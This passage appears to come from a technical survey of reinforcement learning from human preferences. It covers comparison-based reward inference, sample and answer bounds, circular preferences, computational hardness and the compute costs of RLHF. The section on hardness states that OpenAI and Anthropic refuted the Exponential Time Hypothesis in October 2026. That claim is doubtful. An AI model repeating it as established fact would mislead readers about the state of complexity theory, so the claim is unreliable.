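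On two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks, learning from a simulated teacher's scores worked at least as well as PEBBLE, which learned from more than three times as many comparisons. But each score covered an episode of up to 300 steps, while each comparison covered two clips of 50 steps. Three comparisons therefore cover as many steps as one full episode, so a person would have given fewer answers but saved little or no viewing time.

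Liu and colleagues then added random noise with a standard deviation of about 0.6 points to the scores and rounded them to the nearest half point, which lowered performance slightly. When the standard deviation was about 0.9 points, treating larger score differences as more reliable still helped on the button-pressing task but not on the running task. The noise was independent for each score, so the test didn't cover raters who are consistently strict or whose standards drift over time.

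In a final test, two or four people (the paper gives both numbers) taught the robot arm to press a button with about 300 scores each. When they scored a new episode, the screen showed four earlier ones with their scores, two with similar predicted rewards and two with similar movements. People could also change old scores. The researchers showed the earlier episodes to keep the scores consistent. In effect, people were scoring each episode by comparing it with others.

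## What theory proves about the number of samples and answers needed

Wang and colleagues proved that, under fairly broad conditions, an agent learning from comparisons needs no more interactions with the environment than one learning from numeric rewards. This holds even though comparisons can give less information, since numeric rewards determine which of two trajectories is better but a set of comparisons doesn't always reveal the rewards. They also proved that the number of human answers needed depends mainly on how complicated the reward is.

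These results are worst-case guarantees. An upper bound is a number of interactions or answers that is enough for a particular algorithm, while a lower bound is a number that every algorithm needs on at least some tasks.

### Turning choices back into rewards

Wang and colleagues leave an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm unchanged and put an interface between it and the person. When the algorithm queries the reward of a trajectory, the interface returns a number.

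Before training, the interface runs a random policy once to obtain a reference trajectory. It also starts with a set of candidate reward functions, all of them plausible at this point. It then handles each request as follows:

1. If the same trajectory has come up before, the interface returns the same number as last time.
2. Otherwise, it calculates how much better the trajectory is than the reference according to each candidate. If all the results lie within a small tolerance of one another, it returns any one of them, and nobody has to answer a question.
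3. If the candidates disagree by more than that, people compare the trajectory with the reference many times. The interface converts the share of votes into a reward gap by running the Bradley-Terry formula backwards, and returns that gap.
4. After a vote, it deletes every candidate that fits the measured gaps too badly.

Suppose the tolerance is 0.2 and three candidates remain. For one trajectory, their gaps are 0.50, 0.55 and 0.60, which are close enough that the interface returns one of them without a vote. For the next, the gaps are −0.4, 0.2 and 0.9, which are too far apart, so people have to vote. If 71% prefer the new trajectory to the reference, the gap is ln(0.71/0.29), or about 0.9, and only the third candidate remains. With this tolerance, a candidate may differ from the first measured gap by at most 0.05. Measuring the gap that precisely takes about 7,800 votes.

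Wang and colleagues argue against the simpler plan of learning the whole reward function before training the policy. In their view, it would require collecting trajectories that cover everything the agent might do, which is an exploration problem at least as hard as reinforcement learning itself. The interface instead uses the exploration that the learning algorithm does anyway.

### The number of answers

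The theorem applies to any algorithm that can tolerate small errors in its rewards. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the number of answers is at most

$$\frac{d^2}{a^2 g^2}$$

Here d is the eluder dimension, which measures the complexity of the set of candidate rewards. It is the length of the longest series of trajectories in which each one can still expose an error in some candidate that fitted all the earlier ones. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, d is roughly the number of features. The constant a is the smallest slope of the link between reward gap and choice, and g is the largest reward error the algorithm tolerates.

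The formula follows from the steps above. Candidates can disagree on only about d trajectories, so people vote on only about that many. Errors add up across these trajectories, so each gap has to be accurate to about g/√d. Where the link is flattest, an error in the vote share causes an error 1/a times as large in the gap, so the share has to be accurate to about ag/√d. The error in a share shrinks with the square root of the number of votes, so each trajectory needs about d/(a²g²) votes, for a total of about d²/(a²g²).

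A robot, for example, might have 10 possible situations and 4 actions, make 10 moves per episode and earn between 0 and 1 for each move. Every combination of situation and action has its own reward, so d is about 40. If people compare single moves and the target is a total reward within 0.1 of the best possible, the formulas give 4 million episodes and 410 million answers. With 10,000 situations and a reward made of only 5 features, they give 4 billion episodes, because the environment is much harder to learn, but 6.5 million answers, because the reward is simpler.

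At 750 answers an hour, 6.5 million answers would still take over 8,600 hours. Christiano and colleagues needed at most 5,500 answers per task, so the formula is a poor guide to how many a real project will need. It is more useful for showing which features of a task increase the number of answers needed.

Whether extra interactions are needed also depends on g. For small tasks, Wang and colleagues make a standard algorithm tolerant by running it until its own error is half the target, which leaves the other half for errors in the reward. The number of episodes grows with the inverse square of the error, so halving the error takes about four times as many episodes. They can make any other algorithm tolerant too, but only to errors of about 1/N, where N is the number of episodes. With g that small, the limit on answers grows with N².

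Using the algorithm as a black box also wastes answers. When Wang and colleagues built comparisons directly into one algorithm, the number of answers needed grew in proportion to d instead of d³, but it then also depended on how hard the environment was to learn.

### What the slope hides

The slope a looks like a harmless constant, but with the logistic link it shrinks rapidly as the possible reward gaps grow:

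| Largest reward gap | Votes for the better trajectory at that gap | Slope a | 1/a² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | 26 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.105 | 91 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.0066 | 22,600 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.000045 | 485 million |

If each move earns up to 1 and people compare whole trajectories, the total rewards of two ten-move trajectories can differ by 10. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the number of answers can grow exponentially with episode length. They conjecture that a better analysis could replace the smallest slope with the slope at the gaps that matter.

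Part of the growth comes from the method of proof, which allows for as much random variation in a 99.3% majority as in an even split, although lopsided votes vary much less. With this taken into account, the number of votes should grow with 1/a, as in the earlier calculation for a single gap, instead of 1/a². For gaps up to 5, that is a factor of 150 instead of 22,600, but the growth is still exponential in the gap.

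### Why a perfect judge is not enough

The interface can turn votes into rewards only if the link is known. Wang and colleagues use an example with three possible outcomes to prove that this requirement is unavoidable. People prefer the first to the second 70% of the time, the second to the third 80% of the time, and the first to the third 90.3% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the rewards are 0.847, 0 and −1.386. A different link, made of straight lines with a bend, fits the same votes with rewards of 0.2, 0 and −0.3.

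Suppose the agent can either take the second outcome for certain or gamble, with a 61% chance of the first outcome and a 39% chance of the third. (The paper swaps these two probabilities by mistake.) The gamble is worth −0.02 under the first set of rewards and +0.005 under the second, while the certain outcome is worth 0 under both. More votes can't settle which choice is right, because both explanations fit the votes exactly.

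A judge who never makes a mistake causes a similar problem. If the judge always prefers the first of three outcomes to the second and the second to the third, rewards of 0.5, 0 and −1 fit the answers, and so do rewards of 1, 0 and −0.5. An even gamble between the first and third outcomes is worth −0.25 under the first set of rewards and +0.25 under the second, so the answers don't show whether the gamble is better than the second outcome. As in Singh's example of a gamble and a small certain reward, when results vary, the agent needs to know the differences in reward between outcomes as well as their order.

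Some noise makes those distances measurable, because people choose the worse option more often when the gap is small. A perfect judge could also reveal them by choosing between the gamble and the certain outcome, but the interface only shows finished trajectories. Too much noise is also harmful. Suppose gaps run up to 10 and a setting β multiplies the gap in the Bradley-Terry formula, so a higher β means a more consistent judge. Then 1/a² is 485 million for β = 1, about 2,600 for β = 0.1 and about 161,000 for β = 0.01.

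### Comparing good answers with good answers

The interface compares every trajectory with one from a random policy. As the agent improves, nearly all its trajectories beat the random one, so the votes barely distinguish good behaviour from the best.

The same thing happens in online RLHF if one answer comes from the current policy and the other from the starting model. Suppose the starting model's answer is worth 0, the current policy's answer 6 and the best possible answer 8. Against the starting model's answer, the current policy's answer wins 99.75% of the time and the best possible answer wins 99.97%. Against another answer worth 6, they win 50% and 88% of the time.

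Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, report that all earlier guarantees for online RLHF grew exponentially with R_max, the gap between the lowest and highest possible rewards. This gap can be large in practice, for instance when a question has only one correct solution. The earlier proofs limit the error in predicted win rates, then divide by the slope of the curve relating reward to win rate to get the error in reward. According to *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025), a factor that arose from this kind of conversion in one earlier bound disappears when the learner receives numeric rewards.

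Chen and colleagues' algorithm, SE-POPO, avoids the exponential growth by repeatedly changing the policy that supplies the second answer:

1. The starting model serves as the first comparison policy.
2. For a fixed number of rounds, the policy in training writes one answer, the comparison policy writes another, and a person picks the better one. The policy trains on all these labels by direct preference optimization, with a bonus for policies that might win more often against the comparison policy.
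3. The resulting policy becomes the new comparison policy, and training begins again. The number of repetitions is R_max, rounded up.

The bonus makes the policy try answers whose quality is still uncertain. Earlier algorithms based this bonus on how high the reward might be, but SE-POPO bases it on the win rate.

If the comparison policy is far from the best, an ideal policy would beat it almost every time. A new policy that wins nearly as often as the ideal one must earn at least a fixed amount more reward than the comparison policy, so about R_max repetitions are enough to get close to the best policy. Once the new policy's answers are at most 1 point better than the comparison policy's, a lemma limits the new policy's remaining shortfall in reward to 20R_max times its shortfall in win rate, a factor that grows only linearly with R_max.

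The number of samples that SE-POPO needs is at most of the order of

$$\frac{d\,R_{\max}^{7}\,\log|\mathcal{R}|}{\varepsilon^2}$$

where ε is the acceptable loss of reward and |𝓡| is the number of candidate reward functions. The seventh power is a large price. At a range of 10 it equals 10 million, while e¹⁰ is only 22,000. The exponential doesn't overtake it until the range is about 21, at which point the worst answer would beat the best about once in 1.3 billion comparisons. If the older bound grows like e^(2R), as 1/a² does, the crossover comes at about 6.6. The main theorem also assumes that win probabilities are weighted sums of d known features. A simple reward doesn't generally produce such probabilities under the Bradley-Terry model, although Chen and colleagues extend the result to other cases.

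They tested SE-POPO on a language model with 8 billion parameters, using a reward model instead of people to supply the labels. After three rounds of training, its win rate on new prompts was 73.3%, compared with 72.4% for ordinary direct preference optimization and 73.0% for XPO, an earlier exploration method. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a public test that corrects for answer length, the scores were 40.1, 36.1 and 38.2, in the same order. These gains are modest, and SE-POPO's answers were slightly longer. The experiment also left out half of the bonus to save time and didn't vary the reward range, so it can't show whether the exponential growth disappears in practice.

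A separate test, which varied the source of the second answer, is more informative. When both answers came from the latest policy, the average reward rose from −3.35 after the second round to −0.02 after the third. When one answer always came from the starting model, it rose only from −4.09 to −2.63. (The paper's table swaps the two final values, which contradicts its main results.) The win rates against the starting model were much closer, at 91% and 89%, so a policy can beat a weak opponent almost every time and still have much room to improve.

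For single decisions with no later consequences, Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes (2026), in *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits*, prove a sharper result. Their algorithm picks the pair of options with the highest total estimated reward, plus a bonus for uncertainty about the difference between them. Comparing an option with itself earns no bonus, so the early rounds compare different options. Later rounds concentrate on the best ones, where gaps are small and the slope is close to its maximum of 1/4. If rewards are weighted sums of d features, the total reward lost over T rounds is at most of the order of

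$$2d\sqrt{T} + \frac{d^3}{a}$$

No algorithm can improve on the d√T growth of the first term, and learning from numeric rewards gives the same rate. Ben Yahmed and colleagues conclude that preferences are as statistically efficient as direct rewards.

This is true for a large enough T, but until then the second term can dominate. With 10 features and gaps up to 10, the second term is about 22 million, and the first term doesn't match it until about 1.2 trillion comparisons. With gaps up to 2, that happens after about 230,000 comparisons. The second term is probably too pessimistic, since the algorithm did better than nearly all its rivals in simulations of only 2,000 rounds.

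Other recent bounds also contain an exponential factor. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give a larger bonus to pairs of answers unlike those that people have already compared. In theory, the bonus contains 1/a, but in practice they replace this part with an estimate that keeps the bonus at a typical size. For training with a penalty on drifting from the starting model, *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (2026) derives bounds of the same order for comparisons and for numeric rewards. These bounds contain a factor that grows exponentially as the penalty weakens.

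### The price of judging whole trajectories

Wang and colleagues' theorem compares two learners that receive feedback in the same form, so it doesn't measure what the agent loses when feedback covers a whole trajectory instead of each move. If people compare whole trajectories, the algorithm behind the interface must be able to learn from one number per trajectory. Most standard algorithms need a reward after every move, so people have to compare individual moves to use them.

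That loss can be very large. In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) construct tasks with only two moves, in which the agent already knows how the environment works and chooses among options in d-dimensional space. With a reward for each move, an algorithm can find a policy within ε of the best in about d²/ε² episodes. With only the total reward, every algorithm needs a number of episodes that grows exponentially with d, even to get within 0.1 of the best policy. This is because almost all choices earn the same total, and only those close to one unknown direction earn more. Comparing two trajectories gives less information than seeing their totals, so learning from comparisons also takes exponentially many episodes on these tasks.

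On many tasks the loss is much smaller. Chen, Jia and colleagues show that if a single fixed collection of experience could cover the situations that different policies reach well, learning from totals takes at most about H times as many episodes as learning from a reward for every move, where H is the number of moves per episode. Learning from comparisons takes as many episodes as learning from totals, up to a constant factor that depends on how consistent the judge is.

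The algorithm has to estimate rewards and long-term values together to get this guarantee. If it fits the rewards first and then uses that fit to guide exploration, it can get stuck in a region where it never collects the information that would correct it.

Gathering information can also lower performance during training. The lower bound in *From Dueling Bandits to Episodic MDPs* (2025) uses tasks in which every comparison that helps identify the best option puts the agent in situations where it loses more for the rest of the episode. The agent either incurs these losses or learns too little to choose well.

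### Preferences that no reward explains

So far, every choice has reflected an underlying reward, perhaps with noise. Suppose instead that people prefer answer A to B 90% of the time, B to C 60% of the time and C to A 70% of the time. No reward function can reproduce this, because A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C and C higher than A.

Wang and colleagues cite experiments in which individual people had circular preferences. A group can have them even if every member is consistent. If three people rank three answers from best to worst as ABC, BCA and CAB, then two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C and two prefer C to A.

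There is then no best answer in the usual sense, but there is a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. This policy is the von Neumann winner:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\; P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

Here P(π ≻ π′) is the probability that a person prefers a trajectory from π to one from π′. In the example, the von Neumann winner gives answer A one seventh of the time, B two sevenths and C four sevenths. It wins half its comparisons with each answer, while a policy that always gave A would lose to C 70% of the time. C appears most often because it beats A and loses only narrowly to B.

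A von Neumann winner always exists, though it may have to choose at random. Language model researchers look for the same kind of policy and call this Nash learning from human feedback. As *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) explains, these researchers replace the reward model with a model that takes two answers and predicts how likely a randomly chosen annotator is to prefer the first. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) justifies this approach by pointing out that human preferences can be circular.

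If a reward does exist and actions have deterministic results, the von Neumann winner is also the policy with the highest reward. If the results are random, it may not be. In Singh's example, the gamble earns four times as much on average as the small certain reward, but an error-free judge usually prefers the certain reward. If these are the only two behaviours available, the von Neumann winner therefore always picks the certain reward.

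Wang and colleagues find the winner by training two copies of the agent against each other. After each episode, a person compares the situations the copies ended up in, such as two kitchens after cleaning. The preferred copy receives a reward of 1 and the other 0. Each copy's opponent keeps changing, so both need an algorithm that handles rewards that change between episodes.

This method needs a human answer for every episode, so for the small robot with 10 situations, the formula gives about 40 million episodes and as many answers for an error of 0.1 in win probability. In larger environments described by features, the amount of data needed under Wang and colleagues' best guarantee grows with the seventh power of 1/ε. Halving the error then takes 128 times as much data, compared with four times in the reward-based results.

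### How people differ from the judges in the theorems

The theorems treat the link between rewards and choices as known, but occasional careless answers are enough to change it. Suppose people answer at random 10% of the time and the interface uses the plain Bradley-Terry formula. A true reward gap of 6 then produces a 94.8% majority, from which the interface estimates a gap of 2.9. A true gap of 1 is estimated as 0.89. With more votes, the estimates converge to these wrong values.

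The distortion can change the agent's decisions. A 20% chance of gaining 6 is worth 1.2, which is better than a certain gain of 1. With the distorted values, the gamble appears to be worth 0.58 and the certain gain 0.89, so the agent wrongly chooses the certain gain.

The interface also relies on thousands of independent votes on the same pair of trajectories. One person can't provide them, because they would remember their previous answer. Thousands of different people could, but the result would then reflect how many of them agree as well as how far apart the two trajectories are. Wang and colleagues have a similar problem with rankings. In their model, someone who ranks several copies of two trajectories provides many independent comparisons at once, but they admit that real people are unlikely to do this.

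When people compare single moves, the theorems assume that they judge only the immediate reward and ignore what happens next, unlike the chess player described earlier. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) notes that a learner can identify rewards more easily if people are assumed to judge how far each decision fell short of the best one than if they are assumed to add up the reward in a clip.

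The true reward must also be among the candidates. Otherwise, the interface may delete all of them, and the algorithm does not specify what to do then.

Some newer results allow for imperfect judges. Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, in *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback*, prove guarantees for an agent that starts with old labels from a rater of limited competence and then collects new ones. Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, study several judges who each depart from one ideal judge. In every episode, M judges compare the agent's trajectory with one from a fixed reference policy. Adding up how far a judge's choice probabilities differ from the ideal over all K episodes gives at most ω. Leaving out constants and logarithms, every algorithm can lose at least

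$$\max\left\{\sqrt{K/M},\;\omega\right\}$$

and Shi and colleagues' algorithm loses at most the sum of the two terms.

With K = 10,000 episodes and 4 judges, the first term is 50. If each judge is off by an average of one percentage point, ω is 100, and adding more judges can't reduce it. Pooling the labels as if they were unbiased can cause a far larger loss, up to the smaller of ω√K and K. Both are 10,000 here, which is as bad as learning nothing. A judge whose bias never fades adds to ω in every episode, so the loss keeps growing as training continues.

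## What the computation consists of and which parts can be avoided

Guarantees like those of Wang and colleagues cover the number of interactions and human answers, but not the calculations that turn them into a policy. Researchers call these calculations "computationally efficient" in two senses. In theoretical work, the term means that the running time is polynomial, so it grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. In practical work, it means that a training run takes few processor-hours and fits in memory. A polynomial-time algorithm can still be far too slow to use, and the usual methods for training language models run every day without a guarantee of polynomial running time.

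### Why optimism is hard to compute

Many algorithms with good guarantees explore by optimism. They keep every reward function that fits the answers so far and every model of the environment that fits the observed movements. They then pick the policy that would earn the most if all remaining uncertainty turned out favourably:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\max_{r \in \mathcal{R}_t}\;\max_{P \in \mathcal{P}_t}\; V^{\pi}_{r,P}$$

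Here 𝓡_t and 𝓟_t are the plausible rewards and dynamics, and V is the expected total reward of policy π under them.

Learning takes less computation in small environments when every move receives a numeric reward. The algorithm adds a bonus to each rarely tried action and then uses dynamic programming, which works backwards from the last move and records the best action in each situation.

This shortcut fails when people compare whole trajectories, because the uncertainty can't be assigned to single moves. Suppose people's answers show that moves a and b are worth 1 together, but not how much each contributes. A trajectory with only b should then get a bonus, but one with both moves should not, because their combined value is known. The right bonus for b therefore depends on whether a came earlier. Dynamic programming can't take this into account, because it values b regardless of earlier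 moves.

Even the small robot with 10 situations, 4 actions and 10 moves has too many policies to check one at a time. If its choice can depend on the move number, it has 4¹⁰⁰ possible policies, or about 10⁶⁰. *Making RL with Preference-Based Feedback Efficient via Randomization* (Wu and Sun, 2023) describes earlier methods that keep a list of policies that might still be best, or search for the two policies that differ most in ways that are still uncertain. Wu and Sun know of no efficient way to do either, even in small environments.

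### Drawing one reward at random

Wu and Sun's own algorithm replaces the search over plausible rewards with a single random draw. It applies to linear environments, in which rewards and transition probabilities are both weighted sums of d known features. Each round has five steps:

1. The algorithm finds the reward weights that best explain all the answers so far.
2. It draws random weights from a bell curve around this estimate. The curve is wide in directions that the comparisons have not covered.
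3. Working backwards from the last move, it estimates the future value of each action and adds random noise to these estimates too. Where it has little data, it replaces the estimate with the highest possible value.
4. It runs the policy that looks best under these values once, and the previous round's policy once.
5. It draws many pairs of reward weights and checks how much each pair disagrees about the difference between the two trajectories. If the average disagreement exceeds a threshold ε, a person compares them.

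In the example with moves a and b, one draw might value them at 0.9 and 0.1, and another at 0.3 and 0.7. Each draw gives every move its own number, so dynamic programming works again. The uncertainty appears as differences between draws. The value of b alone varies from draw to draw, but a trajectory with both moves is always worth 1.

Every step runs in polynomial time if the number of actions is finite. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the first step maximizes a function with a single peak, so standard methods solve it quickly.

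Leaving out constants and logarithms, the regret over T rounds is at most

$$\epsilon T\sqrt{d} + \sqrt{T}\,d^3 H^{5/2}\gamma + d^{17/2}H^{11/2}\gamma^3$$

and the number of answers is at most d⁴γ⁴/ε². H is the number of moves per episode, and γ measures how hard it is to infer rewards from choices.

The threshold ε trades regret against the number of answers. If we consider only the dependence on T, a million rounds with ε = 0.001 give a regret of about 1,000 and require up to a million answers. Raising ε to about 0.03 cuts the answers to about 1,000 but raises the regret to about 32,000. An earlier lower bound shows that no algorithm can achieve a better tradeoff in T.

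The other factors are very large. With the logistic link, γ² is at least e^H, so γ is at least 148 for ten moves. For the small robot, with d = 40, the last term of the regret bound is then about 4 × 10²⁵. The two policies together can lose at most 20 points of reward per round, so the bound is no better than this worst case until about 2 × 10²⁴ rounds. Wu and Sun acknowledge that the dependence on d and H may be loose. They show that exploration from comparisons does not require an intractable search, but running each round in polynomial time is little help if the guarantee requires that many rounds.

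They also give a version for more complicated models, which samples a reward function and a model of the environment from those still plausible. Sampling is then the computationally demanding part, and researchers usually approximate it by training several networks on resampled data. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning: Randomized Exploration Meets Experimental Design* (2025) instead assumes an ordinary reinforcement learning solver is available and uses it for the planning.

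### Problems that may have no fast algorithm

In some environments, randomization can't help either. *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Reinforcement Learning* (Kane, Lovett and colleagues, 2022) covers environments with two actions, where each action in a given state always leads to the same next state and the best achievable value from any state is a weighted sum of d known features. A learner needs only a polynomial number of interactions in these environments, but Kane and colleagues proved that no algorithm can find a good policy in polynomial time unless NP = RP. If NP = RP, randomized algorithms could quickly solve every problem whose solutions are quick to check, which most computer scientists doubt.

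The proof encodes a logic puzzle, 3-SAT, in the environment. The puzzle is to find true-or-false values that satisfy every condition in a list, such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". In the three-action version of the construction, each situation represents one attempt at a solution. The agent sees a condition that its attempt violates, and each action flips one of the three values in that condition. The agent receives a large reward for a solution, but the reward for failure is so small on average that a fast learner will almost certainly see only zeros when it fails. The agent therefore has to solve the puzzle to find a good policy.

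This result is about numeric rewards, but anyone who has them can turn them into comparisons, so a fast algorithm for learning from comparisons would also solve the numeric problem quickly. Wu and Sun's algorithm is consistent with this result because it requires the transition probabilities to be linear as well.

Kane and colleagues also derived a stronger bound from the randomized Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that 3-SAT takes exponential time even for algorithms that use random numbers. *Exponential Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2023), by most of the same researchers, used this hypothesis to prove that the running time grows exponentially in the fourth root of d or H, whichever is smaller. OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026. The algorithm in Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*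 (2026) uses no random numbers, so it also refutes the randomized version, and both bounds now rest on a false assumption. The result that assumes NP ≠ RP still stands, because the new algorithms are far from polynomial.

Slightly weaker bounds may still hold. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows that many results of this kind also hold under an older assumption, the Satisfiability Hypothesis, with an arbitrarily small loss in the exponent. For the 2023 construction, this suggests an exponent just below the fourth root.

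Another obstacle arises when people value a trajectory as a whole. A person may want a robot to inspect many different roads, so each repeat visit to a road adds less value. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Submodular Trajectory Rewards* (2026) cites a proof that, under standard assumptions, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best possible reward in such problems, even if every action has a predictable result. More labels would not remove this difficulty, because it remains even when the reward is known.

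The range of tractable problems is still growing. *Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback* (2026) gives the first polynomial-time preference algorithm whose average regret goes to zero in a class of environments where similar situations behave similarly. *A Computationally Efficient and Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear MDPs* (Liu, Wei and Zhou, 2026) gives a polynomial-time algorithm for linear environments where the learner receives only one number per episode as feedback and the losses can change from episode to episode.

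### Four models and six operations

For language models, the practical question is how much hardware a training run occupies and for how long. The standard algorithm for RLHF is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which changes the policy in small steps. Besta, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *RPEG*, break each update into six operations on four models:

1. The policy writes answers to a batch of prompts.
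2. The reward model scores them.
3. The reference model, a frozen copy of the starting model, calculates how likely it would have been to write the same words.
4. The value network predicts, at each point in an answer, how much reward the answer will finally earn.
5. The policy trains on the difference between the actual and predicted rewards.
6. The value network trains to predict better.

The third operation provides the penalty for drifting from the starting model. In an example from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the system reduces the score by 0.05 times the average drift. If an answer scores 0.8 and its average drift is 5, its final score is 0.55.

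Memory use depends mainly on which models are being trained. In *Unlocking the Critic*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) count 2 bytes per parameter for a frozen model and 16 for one being trained, because training also requires storing gradients, a more precise copy of the weights and the optimizer's running averages.

The table applies these figures to four models of 4 billion parameters each. Li and colleagues measured the times for the policy and the value network on eight A100 graphics processors (GPUs). Their run had no reference model and used a program rather than a reward model to check mathematical answers, so the times for these two frozen models are estimates from similar passes through the other networks.

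| Model | State | Memory | Time per update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Training | 64 GB | 384 s, of which writing answers takes 181 s |
| Value network | Training | 64 GB | 189 s |
| Reward model | Frozen | 8 GB | About 40 s |
| Reference model | Frozen | 8 GB | About 40 s |
| Total, with 6 s of other work | | 144 GB | About 660 s |

The total excludes temporary storage for the text in progress. Even so, the models alone would fill nearly two of the 80 GB processors.

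Replacing the reward model with a program would reduce memory use and time by only about 6% each. The value network takes 44% of the memory and 29% of the time, but it isn't specific to human preferences, since Li and colleagues used one with a programmatic reward. Comparing four-model RLHF with a single policy trained on a program's score therefore overstates how much computation human preferences add, because the single policy also lacks the value network and the reference model.

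The reward model's share of the memory and time depends on its size. A reward model with 32 billion parameters would take 64 GB and, at the same speed per parameter, about 320 seconds per update.

### Writing the answers

A language model writes one token at a time, and the processors must reread the model's weights from memory for each token. A reward model can process all the tokens of a finished answer at once. *OPPO* (2025) reports that processors run at less than 40% of capacity while the model writes answers, and *RLHFSpec* (2025) attributes more than 68.4% of RLHF time to writing answers.

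Using a program to compute the reward doesn't remove the computation needed to write answers. In *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), scoring answers with a program took 0.003 hours over 150 updates in the first stage of reinforcement learning. In the second stage, writing answers took 81% of each update for a model with 8 billion parameters and 87% for one with 30 billion.

Generating answers took only 31% of the time in Li and colleagues' run. Answers in both projects averaged somewhat under 4,000 tokens, but Li and colleagues stopped theirs at 5,120, while the larger Cantonese model could continue to 16,384. A few very long answers from the Cantonese model therefore held up the rest of the batch. Li and colleagues also trained a value network, which made the other operations in their run take longer.

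A lower limit on length saves time but may reduce quality. When Li and colleagues lowered the limit to 4,096 tokens, 300 updates took 327 GPU-hours instead of 388, and average accuracy on two mathematics tests fell from 48.3% to 46.6%.

Better scheduling can save time without changing what the policy learns. For example, the reward model can score finished answers while the policy is still generating others. Besta and colleagues' system cut the time per update by a median factor of 1.5, and at most 2.5, compared with a widely used system. Letting the stages get further out of sync is riskier. In *OPPO*'s tests, allowing a lag of five updates slowed learning and lowered the final quality.

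### Doing without a trained value network

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) drops the value network, which would cut memory from 144 GB to 80 GB in the example above. But the policy has to write several answers to each prompt so that the algorithm can compare each answer's score with the group's average.

Li and colleagues kept the network but froze it once it predicted well. This shortened each update from 582 to 421 seconds, so 300 updates took 281 GPU-hours instead of 388. Preparing the network had taken 939 GPU-hours, including tests. If the preparation had served no other purpose, it would take about nine runs to save as much computation as it used, but it also trained the policy from which the later runs started.

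### Retraining after each batch of labels

With a reward model and a reference model added, 300 updates in the example would take about 440 GPU-hours. If people label the answers in eight batches and the policy restarts from the same model after each batch, the eight full runs would take about 3,500 GPU-hours.

The reward model adds much less computation. Suppose people compare 200,000 pairs of answers, and each answer is 500 tokens long including the prompt. One training pass over these 200 million tokens would take about 18 GPU-hours at the speed of Li and colleagues' policy updates. Retraining the reward model eight times on a growing dataset would multiply this by 4.5, to about 83 GPU-hours. Continuing from the latest policy, as Ziegler and colleagues did, avoids most of the repeated work.

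Whether retraining is worthwhile depends on the price of labels. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, the seven extra runs cost about $6,200. That would buy about 385 of the lawyers' judgments in *JudgmentBench*, at $16 each, or about 180,000 clip labels, at 3.4 cents each. Retraining could easily recover its cost if it makes expert labels more useful, but it would have to save a great many clip labels to do so. In the 2017 Atari experiments, the computing for a whole run cost less than the labels.

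### Gaussian processes

Some methods use computation to choose better questions. A Gaussian process uses an option's similarity to options already compared to predict how much a person will like it, and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. An algorithm can then choose the comparison that is expected to give the most information.

The calculation uses a table of similarities between all the options compared so far, and the time it takes grows with the cube of the number of comparisons, so doubling the comparisons makes each refit take about eight times as long. Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025) tested such a method in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, using simulated comparisons to find the lowest point of a mathematical function. When the function had two inputs, the method completed an average of 850 comparisons in ten hours.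 If it refits after every answer, the total time grows with the fourth power of the number of comparisons, so 4,000 comparisons would take over 200 days.

With ten inputs, the method ran out of memory after 650 comparisons. The basic table was too small to be the cause, because 650 comparisons involve at most 1,300 options, for which the table needs only about 14 MB of the machine's 13 GB. The failure probably came from other parts of the implementation, so it is weak evidence about Gaussian processes in general.

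Cercola and colleagues' alternative uses an ordinary neural network as the reward model and estimates uncertainty only for its last layer. In their language-model version, this layer has about 512 parameters, so the calculation doesn't grow with the number of comparisons. With ten inputs, the method finished all 4,000 comparisons. With five, it reached the Gaussian process's final accuracy 200 comparisons earlier. Gaussian processes may still need fewer comparisons than reward models trained on randomly chosen pairs, but they had no such advantage over this method.

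### Training the policy directly on comparisons

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, removes both the reward model and the reinforcement learning stage. It starts from the usual goal of RLHF, which is to earn a high reward r without drifting far from the reference model. If β sets the strength of the drift penalty, the best policy for a prompt x is

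$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

where y is an answer and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. The best policy writes the same answers as the reference model but favours those with higher rewards. For instance, if two answers are equally likely at first, β is 1 and their rewards differ by 1, the better one becomes e times as likely as the other.

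Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \ln Z(x)$$

Z would be impractical to calculate, because it sums over every possible answer. But the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, and Z is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels. Putting the policy in place of the reward model then gives a loss for each comparison:

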